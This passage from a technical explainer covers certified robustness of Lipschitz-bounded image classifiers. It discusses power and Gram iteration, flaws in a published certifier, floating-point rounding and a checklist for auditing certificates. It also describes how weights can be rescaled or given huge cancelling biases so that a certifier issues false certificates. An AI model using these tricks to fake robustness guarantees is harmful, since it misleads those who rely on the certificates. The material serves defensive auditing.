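5. Look for signs of masking. These include many gradient entries that are exactly zero, a one-step attack that beats an iterated one, and results that change when all the scores are rescaled.
6. Check every certified image separately, using its own certified radius as the budget. Any success means that the certificate is wrong.

Attacking with a very large budget is another way to test for masking. On CIFAR-10, a Euclidean budget of 27.8 is enough to turn any image into the same uniform grey. The network gives that grey image a single label, so a perfect attack would leave at most 10% accuracy. If accuracy stays well above 10%, the attack is failing.

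The last step in the list is necessary because averages can hide errors. If a network has 60% certified accuracy and 70% accuracy under attack, the averages look consistent even if the attack broke 50 certified images. A single fixed attack budget can also hide errors. If the certifier reports a radius of 0.5 when the correct value is 0.2, an attack limited to 0.141 cannot reveal the mistake.

### Interpreting the remaining gap

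The gap between certified accuracy and accuracy under attack can come from a loose certificate, a weak attack or both.

Tsuzuku and colleagues trained a small network with Lipschitz-margin training and found that the smallest successful perturbation was a median of 1.72 times the certified radius. They split this gap into three parts. The computed Lipschitz bound was 1.42 times the steepest slope they found anywhere, and that slope was only 1.02 times the steepest slope near each image. The smallest successful perturbation was 1.15 times as large as the local slope implied. Most of the gap therefore seems to come from the looseness of the bound, although the searches could have missed steeper slopes or smaller perturbations.

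With a ratio of this size, attacks can also miss a faulty certifier. If the true certified radius is 0.1 and the smallest successful perturbation is 0.172, even a perfect attack at radius 0.15 will fail, so it will not expose a certifier that wrongly reports 0.15. Searching for slopes steeper than the claimed Lipschitz bound is a more sensitive test.

The same ratio helps explain why the accuracy gaps for both SLL and BRONet widen with the radius. If every image could withstand 1.72 times its certified radius, the gap at a radius of 0.141 would consist of images with certified radii between 0.082 and 0.141. At a radius of 1, it would consist of those between 0.58 and 1, a much wider range.

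Certified accuracy can be very close to accuracy under PGD when a network preserves gradients. In the fully connected orthonormal network, the two differed by 0.1 points at a radius of 36/255. In such a network, the difference between two class scores always shrinks along the steepest direction at the full rate the Lipschitz bound allows. The certificate is therefore too conservative only if that direction changes before the attack reaches the decision boundary, which happens more at larger distances. On MNIST at a radius of 1.58, the same kind of network had 54.5% certified accuracy and 82.0% accuracy under PGD.

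Adversarial training can widen the gap between certified accuracy and accuracy under attack by adding robustness that a global bound does not capture. When Qian and Wegman added it to their norm-limited CIFAR-10 network, accuracy under attack at a radius of 1.5 rose from 10.1% to 20.4%. Li and colleagues later found that certified accuracy at a radius of 36/255 fell from 44.5% to 31.4%. On MNIST, adversarial training lowered the average slope near test images from 1.05 to 0.83, an improvement that a local bound might capture.

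## Checking that the certificate is sound

The certified radius comes from a theorem about real numbers, but computer programs have to apply the theorem. One program runs the network, and another, the certifier, computes the Lipschitz bound and compares it with the margin. If the computed bound is too small or the computed margin too large, the certifier can declare a prediction robust when it is not. Poor estimates of the spectral norm, bugs and rounding have all caused such false certificates.

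### Power iteration

Many programs estimate a matrix's spectral norm by power iteration. For a matrix M, the method starts with a random vector v and repeats two steps:

1. Replace v with MᵀMv.
2. Divide v by its length, so that the numbers stay a manageable size.

The estimate is ‖Mv‖/‖v‖. Each iteration multiplies the component of v along each singular direction by the square of that direction's singular value, so v gradually turns toward the direction that M stretches most.

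M cannot stretch any vector by more than its spectral norm, so the estimate approaches that norm from below. Underestimating the norm makes the certified radius too large.

For example, the matrix with 1 and 0.9 on its diagonal has spectral norm 1. If power iteration starts with v at (0.1, 0.995), its first estimate of the norm is 0.90. The estimate reaches 0.94 after ten repeats and 0.998 after twenty. In a twenty-layer network, an estimate of 0.90 for every layer would make the certified radius about eight times too large, and an estimate of 0.998 would make it 4% too large. If v starts at exactly (0, 1), the estimate stays at 0.9 at every step.

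Power iteration can also miss a single bad direction in an otherwise orthonormal matrix. Suppose a 1,000 by 1,000 matrix has one singular value of 1.049 and the rest are exactly 1. A random starting vector typically has only about 3% of its length along the bad direction, and each iteration increases that part by 10% relative to the rest. The bad direction takes about 36 iterations to make up half of the vector's squared length, so a program that stops after ten would report a norm very close to 1.

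Underestimating the spectral norm does little harm during training, and power iteration has the advantage of needing little compute. The final certificate, however, needs a method that cannot underestimate the norm.

### Gram iteration

Tobler and colleagues use Gram iteration, which they credit to a 2023 paper by Delattre and colleagues. It works on the whole matrix instead of a single vector:

1. Set M₀ = M.
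2. Repeat Mᵢ₊₁ = MᵢᵀMᵢ for n rounds.
3. Compute the Frobenius norm of Mₙ, the square root of the sum of its squared entries, and take its square root n times.

The result is an upper bound for two reasons. The spectral norm of MᵀM is the square of the spectral norm of M, so the n square roots exactly undo the effect of the n rounds on the spectral norm. The Frobenius norm is the square root of the sum of all the squared singular values, so it is never smaller than the spectral norm, which is the largest singular value. Each round makes the largest singular value dominate this sum more, which tightens the bound.

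For the same diagonal matrix, the Frobenius norm alone gives 1.345, and the first four rounds give 1.134, 1.046, 1.011 and 1.001. Stopping after the third round in all twenty layers would still give a valid certified radius, but it would be about 19% smaller than necessary.

The Frobenius norm without any rounds is too loose to use. In the networks tested in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (Murray, 2026), simple formulas of this kind overestimated each hidden layer's norm by a factor of 4 to 16. Multiplied over all the layers, the overestimate grew to a factor of between 10⁴ and 10¹⁰.

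Gram iteration needs more computation than power iteration because it multiplies whole matrices. The matrix entries also grow or shrink very quickly. A spectral norm of 2 would become 2⁴⁰⁹⁶ after twelve rounds, so programs rescale the matrix in every round and undo the scaling at the end.

The bound tightens most slowly for orthonormal matrices, because their singular values are all equal. For a 1,000 by 1,000 orthonormal matrix, the Frobenius norm is 31.6, and twelve rounds bring the bound down to 1.0008. A quicker check for such matrices needs only one matrix product, WᵀW. If WᵀW − I has Frobenius norm e, the spectral norm of W is at most √(1 + e). For example, if e is 0.0001, the spectral norm is at most 1.00005, apart from rounding error.

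### Bugs in a published certifier

Leino and colleagues released a certifier with GloRo, their training method. Tobler and colleagues found three ways to make the certifier issue false certificates.

The most damaging flaw was in the rescaling step of power iteration. To avoid dividing by zero, the code added 10⁻⁹ to the length of v before dividing v by it. This makes no difference if the length is around 1, but if the weights are very small, MᵀMv can be shorter than 10⁻⁹. Each division then leaves v shorter than it should be, and the estimated norm is too low. The bug in the SLL layers also came from a similar constant.

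To exploit the flaw, the researchers trained an ordinary MNIST network with 98.45% accuracy and no special robustness, then repeatedly halved the weights of its second-to-last layer and doubled those of its last layer. With ReLU activations, these changes cancel, so the network's predictions and true Lipschitz constant stayed essentially the same. But the certifier's estimate of that constant fell so far that it reported a certified accuracy of 98.42% at a radius of 1.58. The researchers found adversarial examples within that radius for 8,682 of the certified test points.

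The reported certified accuracy was almost equal to ordinary accuracy at a large radius, which is suspicious in itself and a reason to examine the code. In the studies described earlier, networks trained for robustness had certified accuracies of only 54.5% and 63.4% at the same radius.

The second flaw concerned ties. When computing the score of GloRo's "not certified" output, the code should have left out only the predicted class, but it left out every class tied with it. If all the scores were equal, no rivals remained and the code certified the prediction at any radius, although the input lay exactly on the decision boundary. An attacker who knows the weights can search for such an input by gradient descent. Tobler and colleagues did so for networks trained on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Fashion MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing.

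The third flaw came from rounding. With weights of about 10⁻³⁸, the computed Lipschitz constants became exactly 0, so the certifier certified every prediction as robust at every radius.

An attacker could use the first and third flaws to publish a fragile model that appears certified. The flaws seem to have mattered very little in networks trained normally. On three such networks, the original certifier approved at most 0.3 percentage points more test images than a replacement that Tobler and colleagues proved correct.

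### A formally verified replacement

The replacement is written in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier that checks proofs about the code itself. The main theorem is that if the program certifies a vector of scores at a given radius, the prediction stays the same within that radius of every input that produces those scores.

The program computes the Lipschitz constants for the pairs of classes using Gram iteration and exact fractions. To keep the fractions short, it cuts the entries off at 16 decimal places in every round, measures the resulting error and adds it to the bound. It also needs square roots, which fractions usually cannot represent exactly, so it approximates them from above. To find √x, it starts with a number r that is too large and repeatedly replaces it with the average of r and x/r. For √2, starting from 2, this gives 1.5, then 1.4167, then 1.41422, all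 slightly above the true value.

The proof assumes a few standard facts of linear algebra, including the two that justify Gram iteration. It rules out all three of the flaws above.

| Dataset | Radius | Ordinary accuracy | Certified accuracy | Time to compute the constants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.3 | 98.4% | 95.4% | 17 minutes |
| Fashion MNIST | 0.25 | 89.1% | 79.5% | 20 minutes |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.141 | 57.7% | 36.0% | 19 hours |

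Once the program has the constants, it takes about 8 milliseconds to certify each prediction. Its main limitation is that it handles only dense ReLU networks without biases, which perform poorly on CIFAR-10. The best Lipschitz-bounded network at the time had a certified accuracy of 78.1% at the same radius, but it was convolutional, so the program could not check it. Tobler and colleagues expect biases to be easy to add.

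The theorem also describes a network that computes with real numbers. The certifier's own arithmetic is exact, but the network it certifies still rounds.

### Rounding in the certifier

Most programs use floating-point numbers, which keep a fixed number of significant digits, about seven in the 32-bit format and sixteen in the 64-bit format. The computer rounds the result of almost every operation to fit.

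*Getting A-Round Guarantees* (Jin, Ohrimenko and Rubinstein, 2022) showed that rounding when calculating a radius is enough to produce false certificates. It began with linear classifiers, for which the formula gives the exact distance to the boundary. If the computer rounds that distance up even slightly, the certified region extends past the boundary. The paper's attack moves the input straight towards the boundary by the computed radius, then tries thousands of floating-point perturbations close to that one.

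On random linear classifiers, the attack succeeded about half of the time when the program measuring the perturbation could round its length down, and still about 5% of the time when the true length had to be within the radius. The researchers also tested an ordinary MNIST network with 100 hidden neurons, using a solver-based verifier and the looser length measurement. They found an adversarial perturbation for each of 9,671 images, then used the verifier to check whether the network was robust up to that perturbation's length. The verifier wrongly certified the network as robust for 1,531 of these images.

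The error in a radius depends on the number of operations and the size of the numbers, so subtracting a small fixed amount from every radius is not a reliable remedy. In one extreme, constructed example, the error reached about 1,000. Jin and colleagues recommend interval arithmetic, which replaces each number with a lower and an upper limit and rounds them outwards after every operation. The certifier then reports the lower limit of the radius. With this change, the attack on random linear classifiers never succeeded. Jin and colleagues did not test Lipschitz-bounded networks, but the same remedy applies to the margin formula.

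### Rounding in the network

Interval arithmetic in the certifier does not account for rounding errors inside the network. Murray credits Jia and Rinard (2021) with first showing that these errors can cause false certificates. They studied verifiers that find the exact distance to the decision boundary, which leaves no margin for rounding error. A Lipschitz certificate usually understates this distance, so it was possible that the margin would be large enough to offset the error.

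Murray tested this on the three networks from Tobler and colleagues, using their verified certifier. The first search looked for two nearly identical inputs that the network classified differently, even though the certifier had certified one of them at a radius that included the other. It started from a test image, crossed the decision boundary and then narrowed in on the boundary from both sides. It stopped after finding 30 such pairs for each network. In 32-bit arithmetic, the radii were between about 4 × 10⁻⁸ and 2 × 10⁻⁶. These are far too small to matter in practice, but the pairs show that the slack does not always absorb the rounding.

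A second search used the standard radii and ordinary images, with each pixel value at one of the usual 256 levels. It found no false certificates for the three networks as trained. Most of the certified test images had plenty of slack, and the rounding errors were tiny.

The result was different when an adversary could choose the weights. Murray added a bias of 1,000,000 to every neuron in the last hidden layer of the MNIST network and chose biases in the output layer to cancel it. With real numbers, this changes almost nothing, and biases do not affect the Lipschitz constant. But 32-bit floating-point numbers near 1,000,000 are 0.0625 apart, so adding 1,000,000 to 0.3 and subtracting it again gives 0.3125. The output layer adds up many such errors.

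The altered MNIST network was 98.33% accurate, compared with 98.40% before, and the certifier approved 9,549 of the 10,000 test images. For 24 of the approved images, Murray found another ordinary image within the standard radius that the network classified differently. With biases of 3,000,000 on Fashion MNIST and 4,000,000 on CIFAR-10, the certifier issued 204 and 370 false certificates, or 2.5% and 7.9% of the certified images. The true numbers may be higher, because the search can miss some.

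### A correction for rounding

Increasing the Lipschitz constant cannot account for rounding, because a network that rounds has no finite Lipschitz constant. Two inputs can be extremely close and still fall on different sides of a rounding step, which changes the output by a fixed amount. Murray therefore keeps the Lipschitz constant of the real-number network and adds a separate allowance for rounding.

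Let g be the computed gap between the predicted class and a rival, K the Lipschitz constant for that pair of classes, and ε the radius. The certifier approves the prediction only if, for every rival,

g − Kε − E₁ − E₂ > 0.

E₁ bounds the rounding error in the gap at the original input, and E₂ bounds it at every input within the radius. Both bounds are necessary because the proof goes from the computed gap to the real one at the original input, uses the Lipschitz constant to bound the real gap at the perturbed input, and then goes back to the computed gap there. For example, if g is 0.21 and Kε is 0.20, the ordinary test succeeds, but if E₁ and E₂ are both 0.006, the corrected test fails because Kε + E₁ + E₂ is 0.212, which is more than g.

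To find these errors, the certifier works through the network one layer at a time. Suppose that rounding has moved a layer's input by at most D, and that the exact input has length at most r. After the layer, the error is at most about

(‖W‖ + κ‖|W|‖)·D + κ‖|W|‖·r + u‖b‖.

Here b is the layer's bias and |W| is the weight matrix with each entry replaced by its absolute value. The number u is the largest relative error of one rounding, about 6 × 10⁻⁸ in 32-bit arithmetic, and κ is roughly u times the number of inputs to the layer. The first term carries the old error forward, and the other two add new error. The certifier also checks that no number can grow too large for the format. Large biases increase r in the next layer, so this method detects the adversarial networks above and certifies nothing on them at the standard radii. The method also rejected every false certificate from the first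 search.

The correction lowers certified accuracy, but running the network again in 64-bit arithmetic can recover part of the loss. Comparing the two runs gives a much better estimate of the rounding error at the original input, and the second run also tightens the limits on the size of the numbers in each layer. The table shows the results for 32-bit networks. EMNIST contains handwritten letters and digits, and HIGGS contains measurements from particle physics.

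| Dataset | Radius | Certified accuracy, ignoring rounding | With the correction | With the 64-bit run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.3 | 95.4% | 95.2% | 95.3% |
| Fashion MNIST | 0.25 | 79.5% | 78.5% | 79.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.141 | 36.0% | 17.0% | 27.5% |
| HIGGS | 0.1 | 62.7% | 59.1% | 62.0% |
| EMNIST, 62 classes | 0.3 | 75.4% | 74.5% | 75.0% |
| EMNIST, 47 classes | 0.3 | 71.3% | 68.3% | 70.1% |

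CIFAR-10 loses far more than the others because its images are longer relative to the radius. The rounding allowance grows with the length of the input, while the allowance for the perturbation grows with the radius. The length of a CIFAR-10 image is about 207 times the radius, compared with 35 times for EMNIST. The network's size doesn't explain the loss, since the network for EMNIST with 62 classes has the same hidden layers and loses less than one percentage point.

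The correction adds little computation. Certifying an input takes 2 to 16 milliseconds on a laptop. Murray also runs Gram iteration in 64-bit arithmetic with a proven limit on its rounding error, which cuts the time to compute the CIFAR-10 norms from 19 hours to about 20 seconds.

The Rocq proof assistant has checked the theory, but Murray used an unverified Python program for the experiments, and that program handles only dense ReLU networks. The theory also covers the absolute value activation and probably convolutions, but residual connections and separate batch normalisation would each need an extra term. The theory does not cover MaxMin, because MaxMin does not act on each neuron separately, although sorting introduces no rounding.

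Wide orthonormal layers could be a difficult case. For a typical 1,000 by 1,000 orthonormal matrix, ‖W‖ is 1 but ‖|W|‖ is about 25. For inputs with a norm of about 29, similar to a CIFAR-10 image, the formula gives an error allowance of roughly 0.04 per layer in 32-bit arithmetic. Over twenty layers the allowance totals about 0.9, while certifying a radius of 36/255 requires a margin of only 0.2. The actual errors would probably be much smaller, but almost nothing would be certified with this allowance. Running the network in 64-bit arithmetic would make the allowance negligible.

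### Low-precision arithmetic

Large networks usually train and run with 16-bit numbers, and no useful certificates account for rounding at that precision. In the standard 16-bit format, Murray's certifier approved no inputs at all, and it could not handle the CIFAR-10 network because the error bound becomes meaningless for a layer with 3,072 inputs. The search near the boundary found false certificates at radii of up to 0.009, thousands of times larger than in 32-bit arithmetic.

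These results assume that the computer rounds to 16 bits after every operation. Many processors multiply 16-bit numbers but add the products in 32 bits, which is more accurate. Murray calls this a promising way to get useful certificates at low precision, but has not yet worked it out.

LipNeXt trains in bfloat16, a 16-bit format with only two to three significant digits. Rounding the weights to this format can alone break the bound. For example, the matrix with rows (0.6, −0.8) and (0.8, 0.6) is orthonormal, but rounding changes 0.6 to about 0.6016 and 0.8 to about 0.8008, and the rounded matrix lengthens every vector by 0.16%. Together, 32 such layers would lengthen a vector by about 5%.

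LipNeXt regularly resets its weights to the nearest orthonormal matrix, but a reset cannot remove errors that arise when the network runs. Brau and colleagues point out that the validity of the Lipschitz constant therefore depends on the arithmetic of the whole pipeline. Hu and colleagues neither state the precision they used to compute certified accuracy nor analyse rounding. Their published figures may still be close to correct, since errors of a few per cent in the radius would change certified accuracy only slightly, but they are not guarantees about the network as it runs in 16-bit arithmetic.

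Training in low precision need not affect the final certificate, which depends only on the finished weights. A designer can convert them to 32 or 64 bits, make them orthonormal again, measure their norms, and then run and certify the network at the higher precision.

### An audit list

Someone who receives a certified model can check the following:

1. **The claim.** Find out the norm, the radius and the units of the input. Include every step between the original image and the scores. If the program divides pixel values by 0.25 before they reach the network, for example, it multiplies every distance by four.
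2. **The weights.** Compute an upper bound on each layer's norm from the saved file, using Gram iteration or the size of WᵀW − I. For a convolution, bound the whole operation and not only the kernel matrix.
3. **The code.** Look for small constants that prevent division by zero, and for series or iterations that stop early. Check that each of these can only make the radius smaller.
4. **Simple test cases.** Give the certifier a vector of equal scores, which it should never certify. In a ReLU network without biases, halve one layer's weights and double the next layer's many times, and check that the reported radii do not grow.
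5. **The arithmetic.** Certify the same weights that the deployed system uses, in the same number format. Compare the scores with those from a 64-bit run, and be suspicious of very large biases that cancel. For a dense ReLU network, apply the rounding correction.
6. **The results.** Attack each certified input within its own radius, and search for slopes steeper than the claimed bound. Compare certified accuracy with published results for similar networks at the same radius.
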